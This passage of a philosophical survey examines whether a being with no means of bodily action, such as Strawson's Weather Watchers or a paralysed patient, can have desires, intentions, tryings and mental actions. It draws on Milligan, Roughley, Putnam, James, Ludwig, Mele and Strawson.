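2. There could be Weather Watchers, and they would want things, such as rain.
3. They would have no disposition to act.
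4. So wanting something is not the same as being disposed to act so as to bring it about.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise only spells out the theory. Strawson doesn't need Weather Watchers to exist, because the theory is an account of what wanting is, and a single possible exception would refute it. "Act" here means behave in a way that others could observe. *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan 2007) explains that this excludes the kind of action involved in mental arithmetic.

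The second premise gets some support from ordinary life, because people want many things they don't think they can influence, such as for their team to win or the weekend to be dry. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, adds the case of a mother who wants her child to apologise without being prompted by her. She could easily get an apology by prompting the child, but it wouldn't be the one she wants. If some desires are like this, perhaps all of a creature's desires could be.

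That last step is open to question. Some banknotes are forgeries, but they couldn't all be, since a forgery has to imitate a real note. Similarly, perhaps we recognise someone's hope for a dry weekend as a desire only because she also has desires that she acts on. In Strawson's favour, the hope doesn't seem to depend on a desire she does act on, such as her desire for lunch, though that judgement rests largely on intuition.

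Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker reject the second premise in a 2017 chapter discussed in the same blog post. They hold that a desire is a disposition to act, and that someone can desire something only if there is at least one kind of act she doesn't think useless for bringing it about. Strictly, this condition concerns what she thinks, not what she can do, although the post takes it to mean that there is no desire where action is impossible. A Weather Watcher that had never wondered whether it could make rain would satisfy the condition, but would stop satisfying it once it realised that it couldn't act. Kant's definition of choice had a similarly odd result for the patient who didn't yet know that she was paralysed.

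Grief is a more familiar problem for Döring and Eker's condition. Milligan observes that bereaved people want the dead person back while seeing that nothing can be done. A widow who is certain of this fails the condition, so Döring and Eker would have to deny that she desires her husband's return. They could say that she only wishes for it and keep "desire" for states that can guide action. But then the disagreement is partly about the word "desire". Weather Watchers would still have wishes, which would still explain why they were delighted or miserable when the weather changed.

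The blog post takes a middle position. It accepts that we can imagine Weather Watchers with desires but denies that anyone would have reason to ascribe desires to them, since we use desires to explain what people do. It compares such desires to a force that an equal and opposite force always cancels. That force might exist, but no observation would give us reason to believe in it. This is a fair point about an observer's evidence, but the Weather Watcher doesn't need to explain anybody's movements to know that it longs for rain, so its desires could be real even though they would be hidden from others.

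The post also objects to another of Döring and Eker's conditions, that nobody can desire what she believes is already the case. On their view, a desire would vanish whenever someone believed it was satisfied and return if she changed her mind. The post replies that a magnetic field doesn't disappear while the compass is broken. The same reply applies to paralysis. Suppose a woman wants the window open, loses all movement for an hour, and opens the window as soon as she recovers. It is much easier to believe that she wanted it open the whole time than that her desire ended when she became paralyzed and returned when she recovered.

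### Whether they would act if they could

Someone who grants that Weather Watchers have desires can still deny the third premise by saying that Weather Watchers would act if they could. One that wants to be in the sun would walk out of the shade if it had legs. On this view, it already has the disposition to act and only lacks the opportunity to show it.

Milligan gives the right account of the motionless patient. He proposes, as a first approximation, that a person is disposed to act if he is now constituted so that he will *try* to act when certain triggering conditions are met, other things being equal. He says that paralysed people remain agents, though incapacitated ones, and that part of what frustrates them is having dispositions that don't lead to action.

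Whether the reply also works for Weather Watchers depends on what the triggering conditions may include. If they could include anything, Milligan points out, he could claim a disposition to create universes, since he would create them if he turned into a deity with the right powers. He credits Strawson with ruling out some of these claims by requiring that the conditions not include turning the thing into an agent. For example, Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, but a heap of the chemicals that make up his body is not, even though it would applaud if someone first arranged it into a person like him.

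Strawson's limit is hard to apply to Weather Watchers, because we would first need to know whether they are agents. If they are not, giving them legs and nerves turns them into agents, which the limit rules out. If they are already agents because of what goes on in their minds, giving them legs and nerves only gives them a way to act. So the argument can't show that Weather Watchers aren't agents without assuming that they aren't.

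Strawson would do better to appeal to how much would have to change before the motionless patient or a Weather Watcher could act. The patient already knows how to speak and needs one damaged pathway repaired, whereas a Weather Watcher needs limbs, nerves to control them and a long time to learn to use them. A creature that had all this might well walk into the sun, but we can infer little from that about what a Weather Watcher is disposed to do now.

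At most, the Weather Watcher has a disposition to acquire a disposition. Milligan reports that Strawson distinguishes this from already having the disposition, and that Smith (1998), in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*, treats the distinction as a quibble. Milligan thinks it matters a great deal in ethics, because someone who is disposed to murder is corrupt, while someone who could come to be disposed to murder may be no worse than morally weak, as perhaps everybody is.

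He illustrates this with Gandhi. If Gandhi had come to believe that serial murder was desirable under certain conditions, and that those conditions obtained, he would have tried to commit it. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that he had a murderous disposition slightly different from Jack the Ripper's. Milligan therefore adds his own limit, that the triggering conditions can't include changes in what a person believes is desirable, or in which acts he believes would help bring about what he wants. Otherwise everyone would be disposed to do almost anything, and ascribing a disposition to someone wouldn't distinguish him from anyone else.

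The limit matters because Milligan wants to show that ordinary people, not only imaginary creatures, can have desires without dispositions. His examples are *whimsical* desires, which a person can do nothing to satisfy and which are for things she doesn't value in themselves or think her life needs to go well. In one case, a man's best friend has written a paper arguing that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is water. The man has no interest in Torter, but he wants his friend to be right, so once he understands the paper, he wants Torter to be water. Milligan says this desire has a "borrowed seriousness". It is a real desire because the friendship is real, but the man has no inclination to do anything about Torter, not even to gaze wistfully at the night sky.

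A dispositional theorist will answer that the man would act if he thought he could make Torter turn out to be water. Milligan's limit blocks this answer, but the limit is probably too strict. Gandhi's example supports the part about what a person finds desirable, since coming to approve of murder would have changed his character. But learning about a new means needn't change a person's character. A man who has locked himself out of his house wants to get in, and if he learned that the key was under the doormat, he would lift it without having become a different sort of person. It is natural to say that he was ready all along to use any way in he found, and the dispositional theory identifies his desire with this readiness.

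The Torter case doesn't depend on Milligan's limit, though. Even if a machine could turn Torter into water, the man wouldn't use it, because he wants his friend to have been right when he wrote the paper. Like the mother waiting for an unprompted apology, he wants something that his own intervention would spoil. One might still say that the mother is disposed to keep quiet, which is arguably a way of acting. The man has nothing comparable to do or avoid, so his case is better evidence that someone can have a desire without being disposed to bring about its object. But it concerns one desire in a person who acts on many others.

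### Super-spartans

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam used a similar thought experiment against *behaviourism*, the view that to be in a mental state is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. On this view, to be in pain is roughly to be disposed to wince, groan and get away from its cause. Putnam imagined *super-spartans*, who have trained themselves to suppress all of this. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but they don't flinch or sweat, and they mention it, if at all, in a pleasant voice. He then imagined *super-super-spartans*, who won't even admit to being in pain. One of them may think that another minute will make him scream, and that this would disgrace his family, but he shows nothing. Putnam concluded that a person's being in pain entails nothing about how he behaves.

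Max Hocutt replies in *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* that behaviourists claimed only that a person's dispositions to behave vary with his state of mind, in ways that others could find out. Few of them, he says, claimed that everyone in pain behaves in the same obvious way. On their view, Spartans needn't groan, as long as they behave differently when they are in pain than when they aren't.

The super-super-spartans seem designed to remove even that difference, but behaviourists can say that something stops their dispositions from showing, as packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking. A super-super-spartan may be disposed to scream but have an even stronger desire not to.

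Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, thinks this kind of answer may avoid the counterexample without solving the underlying problem. How pain interacts with desires is part of what pain is, so the desire to hide pain isn't an outside interference like the packing. An analysis of pain therefore has to mention desires, and an analysis of desires has to mention other mental states. The behaviourist then seems to explain the mind in terms of itself. Schlosser argues that behaviourists can escape this circle by referring to the inner states that underlie dispositions, although he rejects behaviourism on other grounds.

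Whatever the answer about pain, super-spartans are a less extreme case than Weather Watchers. They have working bodies, which they keep still by a continual effort of will. If one of them stopped caring about his family's honour, he would scream. Staying silent is something they do, much as the prisoner refuses food, so they aren't an example of beings that can't act. A Weather Watcher has nothing to hold back, and anyone who says that something masks its dispositions is assuming that it has some.

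The motionless patient is an intermediate case. She isn't keeping herself still, but her injury prevents her from acting on her dispositions, as packing prevents a fragile glass from breaking. A dispositional theorist can therefore accept that she has desires without giving up the theory, and can do so even if Strawson's argument fails.

### Desire and feeling

Strawson thinks desire is more closely connected with pleasure and displeasure than with action. Roughley quotes him calling the connection "internal" or "constitutive", and suggesting that a reliable tendency to react with pleasure or displeasure may be enough for desire. On this account, wanting isn't always a sensation. In *Mental Reality*, Strawson accepts the ordinary view that a man can like olives while in a dreamless sleep. But he thinks only a being capable of experience can like anything, and he admits that he is expounding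 an intuition here, not giving an argument.

Strawson replaces the disposition to act with another disposition, the tendency to feel pleased. Roughley accepts the argument against tying desire to action but asks why desire should be tied to feeling instead, since both are typical of human desire and neither seems essential to it. He suspects Strawson of generalising from our own case, which Strawson himself warns against.

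Roughley examines several ways of connecting desire with feeling. John Locke thought that wanting something was feeling uneasy without it. That fits hunger, but a woman deciding how to spend the first day of her holiday doesn't check herself for signs of discomfort. Another view is that wanting something means expecting to enjoy it. But people want their children to do well after they themselves are dead, and a man may want to take cold showers for his health without expecting to enjoy them. Moritz Schlick proposed that people want what they enjoy imagining. But someone can want to go to a concert a friend has recommended without knowing enough about it to imagine it, and people enjoy imagining events that would horrify them if they happened.

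On another view, the closest to Strawson's own, someone wants something to happen if she *would* feel pleased on coming to believe that it had. Roughley objects that people would then have to discover their desires by watching their own reactions, whereas they usually just know what they want. The view also implies that people have desires they don't have. A man may be disposed to enjoy dishes he has never heard of, but he doesn't want them yet. Finally, people often suffer when they don't get what they want, but that suffering presupposes a desire, so it can't explain what a desire is.

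Roughley prefers Anthony Kenny's suggestion that to want something is to have an attitude expressible as "Let it be the case that...". On this view, someone who wants rain has set a standard for the weather. Trying to meet the standard and being pleased when it is met are typical symptoms of the attitude. Roughley therefore imagines *Disaffected Weather Watchers*, who have lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure as well. They still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them, but they don't mind either way. Belief is the one capacity they can't lose, because setting a standard for how things are to be requires some conception of things being one way or another.

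It is hard to see why this counts as wanting. A child on a long journey can count the red cars that pass without wanting any of them to be red, and the Disaffected Weather Watchers seem to be doing something similar with rain. Roughley partly concedes the point when he says that perhaps we wouldn't call what remains "wanting" in the everyday sense. To show that wanting doesn't require feeling, he imagines cleaners who knock at an office door and say they want to empty the bin. They needn't care about the bin or look forward to emptying it, but they do empty it. The football fan cares about the result but can't influence it. These examples show that either symptom of wanting can be missing, but not that both can be missing at once.

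So Strawson's original creatures are better candidates for having desires than Roughley's, because they mind about the weather even though they can't act on it. Peter Carruthers gives this some support from psychology in *Pleasure and Desire*. He divides desire into an urge to act, which leads to movement unless inhibited, and *valence*, the pleasant or unpleasant side of a desire. In his view, valence enters directly into decisions, while the urge matters only indirectly, because resisting it takes effort and is unpleasant. If so, a being without motor urges might still have the part of desire that enters directly into decisions. But the evidence comes from creatures with bodies, and it doesn't show that valence could exist in a creature that had never had a body.

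### From wanting to intending

Strawson describes Weather Watchers as having sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires. He doesn't mention decisions or intentions, which don't automatically come with the rest. A farmer may want sunshine on Saturday for her daughter's wedding and rain that day for her barley. She can have both desires for weeks without being confused, but she would be confused if she intended both to hold the wedding on Saturday and to cancel it, because an intention settles what she is going to do.

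Desires can also concern almost anything, including the past and the chemistry of distant planets, whereas intentions concern one's own actions. The farmer can't intend for it to rain unless she thinks she has some way of making it rain, though she can intend to put up a tent in case it does.

A Weather Watcher can't act on the weather's changes, even by putting up a tent. If it wants both sun and rain, one desire may be stronger, and this may affect how it feels when the clouds arrive, but it has nothing to decide. It could care intensely about the weather all its life without ever forming an intention. Such a creature would have desires but no will, and so no agency in itself. The being without effectors is supposed to make decisions as well as want things, and the Weather Watchers don't show that this is possible.

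A being without means of action might still have conditional intentions. The motionless patient can resolve to thank her brother as soon as she can speak. That settles what she plans to do, so if she recovers and says nothing, she has forgotten, changed her mind or failed to do what she intended. A Weather Watcher that thinks "if I could walk, I would go to the hills" seems only to be daydreaming, since it doesn't expect ever to walk and has nothing to prepare. But if it mistakenly believed that it would grow legs in the spring, it might form a real intention to go, and nothing in Strawson's description rules out such a mistake.

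Weather Watchers might also have intentions about their own thinking, because Strawson excludes only behaviour that others could observe. One of them might decide to stop brooding about the drought and work out how many days have passed since the last rain. If deciding and calculating are things it does, it has a will and some means of using it. Strawson would probably reject this. *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017) reports that he later argued that decisions are not under intentional control and so are not actions. On that view, a Weather Watcher can prepare its mind for a decision, but reaching the decision isn't something it does.

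## Trying when the body does not respond

Trying comes between wanting something and doing it. Here, trying to do something means setting oneself to do it, whether or not one succeeds. If the motionless patient can try to lift her hand, she does more than wish that it would rise. But it is hard to say what her trying could consist of when no muscle moves.

Philosophers often approach this subject through a question in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953, section 621). He asks what would remain of raising his arm if he subtracted the arm's going up. An arm can also go up in a spasm, or because somebody else lifts it, so raising one's arm seems to involve more than the movement. Young, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Philosophy of Action*, takes Wittgenstein to be asking what distinguishes the things people do from the things that merely happen to them.

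If the bodily movement is taken away from an action, what remains may be an act of will, which we ordinarily call "trying". Or perhaps nothing remains that could exist by itself, just as no smile remains without a face. Paralysis seems to offer a test, because it removes the movement and may leave everything else in place.

### Landry's patient

The best-known case is that of a man who had lost the feeling in his limbs. James quotes an 1855 report on him by a doctor named Landry in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). The man could easily touch each finger with his thumb when his eyes were open. With them closed, he could still move a limb on request, but he couldn't tell how far it had gone or even whether it had moved. When Landry held the limb still, the man didn't notice and supposed that it had gone where he meant to put it.

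Philosophers sometimes tell a more dramatic version of the story. George, in *Action, Behavior, and Bodily Movement*, attributes to James a version in which experimenters blindfold a man, anaesthetise his arm and fasten it down. They ask him to raise it over his head, and he thinks he has. When they take off the blindfold, he is amazed to see the arm still on the table. Landry's report includes neither the straps nor the amazement. The amazement may come from a neighbouring case in James's chapter, a boy who had no sensation except through one eye and one ear. His doctor arranged the blindfolded boy's limbs in odd positions, and the boy was astonished when he saw them.

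George argues that the man in his version acted, although his arm did not move. The man was aware of having done something, even if he described it wrongly. He did it intentionally, since he meant to carry out the request, and he had control over it, since he could have done nothing instead. George thinks anything that meets these conditions is an action. He adds that it would be artificial to suppose that this kind of action occurs only while a limb is injured. He concludes that it must occur in ordinary movement too, and he calls it volition.

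Neither version quite carries out Wittgenstein's subtraction, because the man's muscles may have been working. Landry's patient could move his limbs, so he was probably pushing against the doctor's hand without feeling it, as the prisoner might push against his locked door. Ludwig describes a stricter case in *Let me go and try*. Someone secretly injects a man with succinylcholine, a drug that blocks the nerve impulses to his muscles. The man decides to raise his arm and sets out to do it, but no muscle contracts. He still seems to have tried. Philosophers call this *naked trying*, because the person tries, apparently without performing any action.

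Real patients describe something similar. According to *Trying and Mental Causation*, people who have recently lost a limb, or the use of one, sometimes claim to be moving it, and when told that it never moved, they insist that they at least tried. In *Trying, Paralysis, and Volition* (1975), Hugh McCann complained that philosophers had mostly ignored such people, preferring to work out a priori what a paralysed person could try to do, in ways that suited their objections to acts of will.

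### From failed actions to successful ones

Suppose the motionless patient wakes after her stroke, doesn't yet know what has happened, and tries to reach for a glass of water. Her arm stays still because a pathway in her brain is damaged. If the pathway had been intact, her arm would have moved, but everything up to the point of damage would have been the same. It is hard to believe that whether she tried depends on the condition of that pathway. So if she tried when she failed, she would also have tried if she had succeeded. This reasoning generalises to what Ludwig calls the *ubiquity thesis*, that all intentional actions involve trying.

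Brian O'Shaughnessy defends the thesis on the grounds that any action might fail. The blog post *Are you trying?* (2016) quotes him as saying that no situation "bears a charmed life", since something completely abnormal could always happen. The post questions whether this is a good enough reason, and on its own it isn't. That an action might have been a mere attempt doesn't show that it involves an attempt when it succeeds. But O'Shaughnessy can add an onlooker to the argument. Suppose a nurse has seen the patient's scans and expects her arm to stay still. The nurse says "she's trying to reach the glass", and then the arm moves. What the nurse said still seems to have been true, even though she was wrong about the patient's chances.

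Volitionists conclude that trying is an inner act. H. A. Prichard held that all anyone does in acting is will, a view Cleveland calls classical volitionism. Prichard's followers relied on introspection. According to Cleveland, attacks by Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle apparently put an end to arguments of that kind, but volitionism revived when philosophers began to argue from the ordinary concept of trying. O'Shaughnessy identified trying with willing in 1973 and treated it as a component of actions such as raising an arm. Jennifer Hornsby (1980) and Carl Ginet (1990) also took tryings to be mental events.

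McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, reaches a similar position by correcting Davidson's remark that we never do more than move our bodies and "the rest is up to nature". McGinn suggests it would be more accurate to say that we never do more than try, since the body is part of nature too, and a paralysed patient whose physiotherapist asks her to move her arm may be unable to. If so, when the motionless patient tries to reach for the glass, she does all that a healthy person does, and only the result is missing. She would then have agency in itself in a strong sense.

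However, the ubiquity thesis doesn't establish this. Fred Adams and Alfred Mele (1992) think trying is a process that sometimes stops inside the head and sometimes extends to the limbs or even beyond the body. On their view, successful trying is identical with the action. When a healthy person reaches for a glass, her trying may therefore include everything the patient does and also the movement of her arm.

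Cleveland goes further in *Acting, Willing and Trying* (1986) and identifies physical tryings with physical movements the agent performs. Ruben describes the choice as whether to place trying in the mind or in the world, which includes the agent's body. The second option has difficulty with naked trying, since there is no movement to identify it with.

### Whether there are acts of will

Ryle's best-known objection to acts of will, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), is that they lead to a regress. Suppose raising an arm is voluntary because an act of will causes it. If that act of will is itself voluntary, another act of will must cause it, and so on without end. If it isn't, it is hard to see how it could make raising the arm voluntary.

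McCann answers that willing differs from the actions it explains. According to *The Works of Agency*, Metapsychology's review of his book, the regress starts if we take bodily movements or exertions as basic, but willing is a kind of thought and doesn't need a further act behind it. This stops the regress, but Ludwig asks why we then need the extra step of willing. If people can will without first doing something else, perhaps they can move an arm that way too. He adds that people generally know what they intend, yet he finds no intentions in himself to perform acts of will.

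Another objection is that "trying" isn't the name of an inner event. Wittgenstein remarks in section 622 that when he raises his arm, he doesn't usually *try* to raise it. On this view, people speak of trying only when there is some doubt or difficulty, so it would be a mistake to look for trying in actions that go smoothly. Paul Grice's work on conversation suggests a reply. It would be misleading to say that a healthy woman tried to pick up her cup, because listeners would infer that something had gone wrong, but it could still be true.

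Ludwig leaves open whether trying requires some doubt or difficulty, but either way he denies that trying is a thing. He thinks "I tried to open the door" is short for "I did something with the intention of opening the door", where "did something" stands in for a more specific verb, such as "pushed". There is some grammatical evidence for this view. We can say "his violent opening of the door" and "his openings of the door", but not "his violent trying to open the door" or "his tryings to open the door". If he is right, asking what all tryings have in common is like asking what all cases of doing something have in common.

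This account fits the prisoner, who pushes his door with the intention of opening it, and the patient who can still move an eye, who blinks with the intention of answering a question. But the man with the paralysing drug doesn't seem to do anything with the intention of raising his arm. Ludwig answers that "doing" covers more than actions, since people also use the word for sleeping, snoring and getting sunburnt. In this loose sense, the man does something when he starts to carry out his intention to raise his arm now. He recognises that now is the time, and a process begins that would normally lead to movement. Ludwig thinks this is enough for trying but doesn't count it as an action.

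So Ludwig and George agree that a paralysed person can try, but disagree about whether she acts. George's best argument that she does is that she controls what happens, since she could have refused. Ludwig can reply that she controls whether she forms the intention, and that nothing further happens that she needs to control. His account is simpler, and grammar supports it, though not decisively. But it leaves something out, because if the patient sets herself to reach for the glass, fails, and sets herself to do it again, it seems odd to class this with non-actions such as snoring.

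Thor Grünbaum is more sceptical in *Trying and the Arguments from Total Failure* (2008). He doubts that we understand naked trying well enough to build a theory of action on it, though he doesn't claim that it is impossible.

### Believing that it is impossible

The patient can try to reach for the glass before she knows that she is paralysed. It is less clear whether she can still try once she knows. Many philosophers hold that a person cannot intend, or at least cannot rationally intend, to do what she believes is impossible. If trying involves intending, the same limit applies to trying. Hume's description of paralysis, which Ludwig quotes, fits this view. Hume writes that a man suddenly struck with palsy in a leg or arm "frequently endeavours, at first" to move it, which suggests that he stops trying once he learns that he cannot.

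James's position on this question is unclear. He begins his chapter by saying that people merely wish for something if they sense that they can't attain it, and will it if they believe they can. This is close to Kant's distinction between wish and choice. But later James claims that he can will a distant table to slide across the floor towards him, and that this is "as true and good willing" as when he wills to write. In a footnote he admits that many people say they can't do this, and that he can do it only by ignoring the thought that it is impossible. He thinks the disagreement may be partly about the word "will", but he suspects that people also differ psychologically.

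Ludwig gives a better reason for thinking that people can try the impossible. A woman is certain that she can't lift a boulder, but her friend doesn't believe her. She can try to lift it to prove her point. If someone offered her a million euros to try, and she pulled with all her strength, it would be unfair to refuse to pay her because she had expected to fail. This counts against the objection that she is only pulling as hard as she can, not trying to lift the boulder.

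If she can try to lift the boulder, either she also intends to lift it, or trying doesn't require intending. Ludwig defends the first option, because someone can form an intention for a reason other than the hope of carrying it out. He thinks "I intend to lift it" sounds odd only because people usually say such things when they expect to succeed.

Michael Bratman (1984) defends the second. He imagines a woman playing two video games, one with each hand. In each game she has to guide a missile to a target, but the games are linked so that she can't hit both targets. Bratman says she can rationally try to hit each target, though it would be irrational to intend to hit each, since she knows she can't hit both. Ludwig replies that she is trying to hit one or the other, and that guiding a missile towards a target isn't always trying to hit it.

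On either view the motionless patient could keep trying. She might do so because her physiotherapist asks her to, or to find out whether anything has changed. She also has reason not to be certain that she will fail. The actor Christopher Reeve, who was paralysed from the neck down in a riding accident in 1995, found about five years later that he could move a finger. Like the woman with the boulder, the patient knows how to try, because she has reached for thousands of glasses.

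The prisoner, too, can try a door he believes is locked. But he isn't yet trying to leave when he decides to go at the first chance or saves bread for the journey. Ludwig distinguishes preparing to do something from trying to do it. In his example, a man who buys a can of paint to paint his house isn't trying to paint it until he begins to put paint on the walls. If the motionless patient merely resolves to thank her brother when she recovers, she isn't trying to thank him either, because to try she must set herself to speak.

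### What paralysed people report

Few first-hand reports exist of what it is like to try to move a paralysed limb. Jonathan Cole, a British neurophysiologist, has done more than most to collect and compare them. He interviewed people with spinal cord injuries and considered their accounts alongside those of people who had lost sensation and of volunteers whom researchers had temporarily paralysed. He found that paralysis affects the experience of intention in different ways. Some people regained a sense of agency while still paralysed, and a loss of sensation could make it harder to direct a command to the right part of the body.

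It is unclear what such a sense of agency consists of. A man who can't move his arms may feel like an agent because he gets a lot done by telling an assistant where to put things. His report of that feeling would then be evidence that he can act through other people, not that he can still try to move his arms.

Reports conflict about what trying feels like. James quotes the neurologist Charlton Bastian, who wrote in 1869 that a man with completely paralysed legs will say that willing them to move brings no feeling of energy spent, only a sense of "utter powerlessness". But after a stroke weakened one side of his body, the Norwegian neuroanatomist Alf Brodal wrote in 1973 that making a very weak muscle contract took great mental effort, which he experienced as a force of will. However, Brodal's muscles still responded a little, while the legs of Bastian's patient didn't respond at all.

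James thought all feelings of muscular effort come from the body. When a man with a paralysed arm tries harder to move it, he frowns, heaves his chest and clenches his other fist, and in James's view this is the effort he feels. If James is right, the motionless patient can't feel any effort of this kind, because she has no working muscles to strain. But he would still say that she wills, since he thinks willing is complete once the idea of the movement prevails in the mind. *Motor commands contribute to human position sense* (Simon Gandevia and colleagues, 2006) suggests he was wrong about the feeling. The researchers paralysed and anaesthetised volunteers' hands. When the volunteers tried to move their hands, they felt them shift in the intended direction. So an attempt can affect what a person feels even when the limb neither moves nor sends back any sensation.

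These results also bear on Ludwig's remark that he finds no acts of will in himself. In *Agency with impairments of movement*, Cole cites Charles Bell's 1833 observation that people stand and move without noticing how much they are doing until they have to walk along a narrow ledge. People might similarly fail to notice their own trying as long as their bodies respond. This weakens Ludwig's argument from introspection, but it doesn't show that this unnoticed trying is an act of will.

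It is also unclear how far to trust such reports. McCormick and Thalberg, in *Trying*, call what a person is trying to do a prime example of something she knows without observation. The motionless patient doesn't need to look at her hand to know that she is trying to lift it. But Mylopoulos, in *A Cognitive Account of Agentive Awareness*, describes anosognosia for hemiplegia, in which people paralysed on one side fail to register their paralysis and sometimes report acting with the paralysed limb. They are wrong about the limb but could still be right that they tried to move it. However, their belief that the limb moved may come from expectation, and so could their belief that they tried.

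The patient who can still move an eye can use it to spell out a description of her attempts to move her hand, but the motionless patient can't describe hers, although brain scans can sometimes show that someone in her condition is following instructions. Nearly everyone who has described such attempts had moved normally before, so we can learn little from their reports about a being that never has.

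### A being that has never moved

James thought that such a being couldn't will a movement. In his view, we have to discover what our bodies can do by doing it involuntarily, and we can aim at a movement only after it has left an image in our memory. He describes a small child at a railway station who turned pale, burst into tears and ran to hide his face when an express train thundered past. James believed that the child was almost as astonished by his own behaviour as by the train.

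Taken strictly, this claim is too strong. Ludwig points out that a man who has never wiggled his ears can try to do it after seeing someone else do it. He doesn't know which muscles to use or what it should feel like, so he experiments blindly. James himself sets aside, for simplicity, the learning of movements by watching others. Still, the man is familiar with his own face, and he can raise his eyebrows or clench his jaw to find out whether that helps.

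The being without effectors has nothing to experiment with. James says that when he wills a table to slide across the floor, he makes a bodily effort, so even his attempt at the impossible uses habits he acquired by moving. The being has no such habits. If it has somehow learned about cups, it can picture one moving and want it to move, but this seems to be only a wish.

Ruben's account of trying may not show that the being is trying to move the cup. As Ludwig reports it, someone tries to do a thing if she would do it intentionally, given the same wants, enough skill and nothing in the way. The being might well move the cup if it had enough skill and a suitable body. But a woman lying on a sofa and wishing she could play the violin might also play if she suddenly had the skill, and she isn't trying to play. Ludwig suspects that such conditionals are true because of what trying is, and that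 they don't explain it. The conditional is more informative for the motionless patient, because she already has the skill.

A person can therefore try to move without the specific ability to do so, as the patient does, and without ever having made that movement, as the ear-wiggler does. But trying does seem to require some idea of how to begin, which people get from moving.

Perhaps trying to move doesn't require having moved before. An exact duplicate of the motionless patient, with her apparent memories of reaching for things, could presumably try to reach for a glass although it had never moved. Its ability to try would then depend on the know-how it has now, however it got it. A being without effectors could have such know-how only if its maker had given it the mind of a creature that moves, which would make it much more like the patient than the original description suggests.

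The being can still try to do things in thought. Ludwig's examples include trying to remember a childhood friend's face and trying not to think about elephants. The being could try to recall how a proof began, lose track and start again from a different step. It could learn from this how to try, even if it had never had a body to move.

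## Whether deciding and thinking are already actions

When a being tries to recall how a proof began, no muscle moves and nothing outside it changes. If this is still something the being does, there is a short argument that it is an agent:

1. Deciding is something a being does intentionally.
2. Whatever a being does intentionally is an action.
3. Whatever can act is an agent.
4. So a being that can decide is an agent, even if its decisions change nothing outside it.

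The third premise only repeats the definition of an agent. The second comes from the usual account of agency, which explains action in terms of intention and doesn't mention bodies. Antonia Peacocke, in *Mental Action*, describes mental actions as things people do with their minds, just as bodily actions are things they do with their bodies. Her examples include adding 67 and 78, recalling a birthday party, attending to one's breath and deciding to go to the park, provided that people do these things intentionally. She contrasts them with things that usually just happen, such as feeling a tickle or "hearing" the same song repeatedly in one's head. Someone who thinks that every action must affect the agent's surroundings will reject the second premise, but will need a better reason than the fact that most familiar actions have such effects.

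Whether thinking is an action depends on whether the thinker directs her thoughts, not just on whether they are free from physical constraint. A prisoner who can't leave his cell can still imagine being anywhere he likes. But *Mental Actions*, a review of a collection of essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that chains don't limit what a person dreams either, and nobody thinks that having a nightmare is a free act.

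The review also describes a difficulty in explaining how she could direct her thoughts. When a woman raises her arm, she can have the movement in mind beforehand, and this helps explain why her arm goes up. But if she has a particular thought in mind beforehand, she is already thinking it. She may start with a rough idea of what to picture, such as the wallpaper in her childhood bedroom, but it is unclear in what sense she then guides the image that comes to her.

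### Deciding

Mele (2021), in *Deciding*, defines deciding to do something as a momentary mental action of forming an intention to do it. The deliberation before a decision isn't part of it, and people can also acquire intentions without deciding. For example, a man walking home by his usual route intends to turn left at the church, but he probably never asked himself whether to.

Suppose the motionless patient wonders whether to spend the afternoon going over an old quarrel or reciting poems to herself, and decides on the poems. She can't have intended beforehand to decide on the poems, because then she would already have settled the question. So if doing something intentionally requires intending to do it, she didn't decide on the poems intentionally, and the first premise is false. Mele rejects this requirement, arguing that ordinary decisions are counterexamples to it.

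He seems right about this case. The patient did intend to make up her mind, and her decision carries out that intention. That alone doesn't make her choice of the poems intentional, since someone who means to draw a card and draws the seven of hearts doesn't draw the seven intentionally. But the patient chooses the poems because she thinks they will calm her, not by luck.

Wu, in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, is more cautious. He assumes that nobody can intend to decide on a particular option, and infers that the agent doesn't control the decision itself. But he regards the decision as the automatic end of deliberating, a longer action that she does control. Once the patient sees that the reasons favour the poems, there is nothing more for her to do. If Wu is right, the argument should begin with deliberating instead of deciding, and its conclusion still follows for any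 being that deliberates on purpose.

Thomas Pink's account is less favourable to a being without means of action. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Pink thinks a decision is a goal-directed action, and that making one is rational only if it is likely enough to lead to what was decided. The patient's decision to recite poems meets this condition, but a decision to walk out of the hospital tonight would not. So on this account, a being without means of action could rationally decide what to think about, but apparently not what to do to the world.

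### Strawson on waiting for thoughts

Christopher Peacocke counts deciding, judging, calculating and reasoning as actions. Strawson, who invented the Weather Watchers, denies in *Mental ballistics* (2003) that any of them are. He thinks agency plays only a small part in thought. In a passage that Seli quotes, he wants some coffee and finds himself wondering where the filter papers are, without having set out to wonder this.

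Strawson accepts that people also think deliberately. They can set their minds to a problem, bring back their attention when it wanders, or clear their minds so that an idea can come. He regards these as actions, but only preparatory ones, after which the thinker waits for what he calls the "natural causality of reason" to produce a result. Brent (2018) summarizes Strawson's view as the claim that mental action consists in triggering the delivery of content to consciousness.

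Strawson argues that a person can get herself to have a thought only by doing something else, and that she doesn't have intentional control over the thought that arrives. Two comparisons support this view. Someone who jumps off a wall acts, but her fall isn't a further action, and the growth of a tree isn't something the gardener who planted it does.

Seli asks what kind of control is missing. One possibility is that people don't know in advance what they will think. Someone who sets out to divide 288 by 12 doesn't yet know that she will think of 24. But it would be unreasonable to require her to know this, because then she wouldn't need to calculate. Another possibility is that an intention to think can only produce some thought or other. Seli replies that an intention can start a process that leads to one particular result, much as turning on a washing machine makes the clothes tumble in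 one particular way, although nobody has planned it.

Seli thinks Strawson's main point is that people bring about their thoughts indirectly. But raising an arm is indirect too, since it depends on nerves and muscles that operate without further guidance. If indirectness keeps calculating from being an action, it seems to rule out nearly every bodily action as well. A person's beliefs and desires cause even the decision to start thinking, so the few mental actions that Strawson accepts might not count as actions either. Seli prefers to say that some mental actions are basic and that people perform others by performing these.

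Wu finds a similar problem in Strawson's examples of preparation, which include silently imagining key words and rehearsing inferences. Imagining and inferring are the kinds of thing that Strawson says happen automatically.

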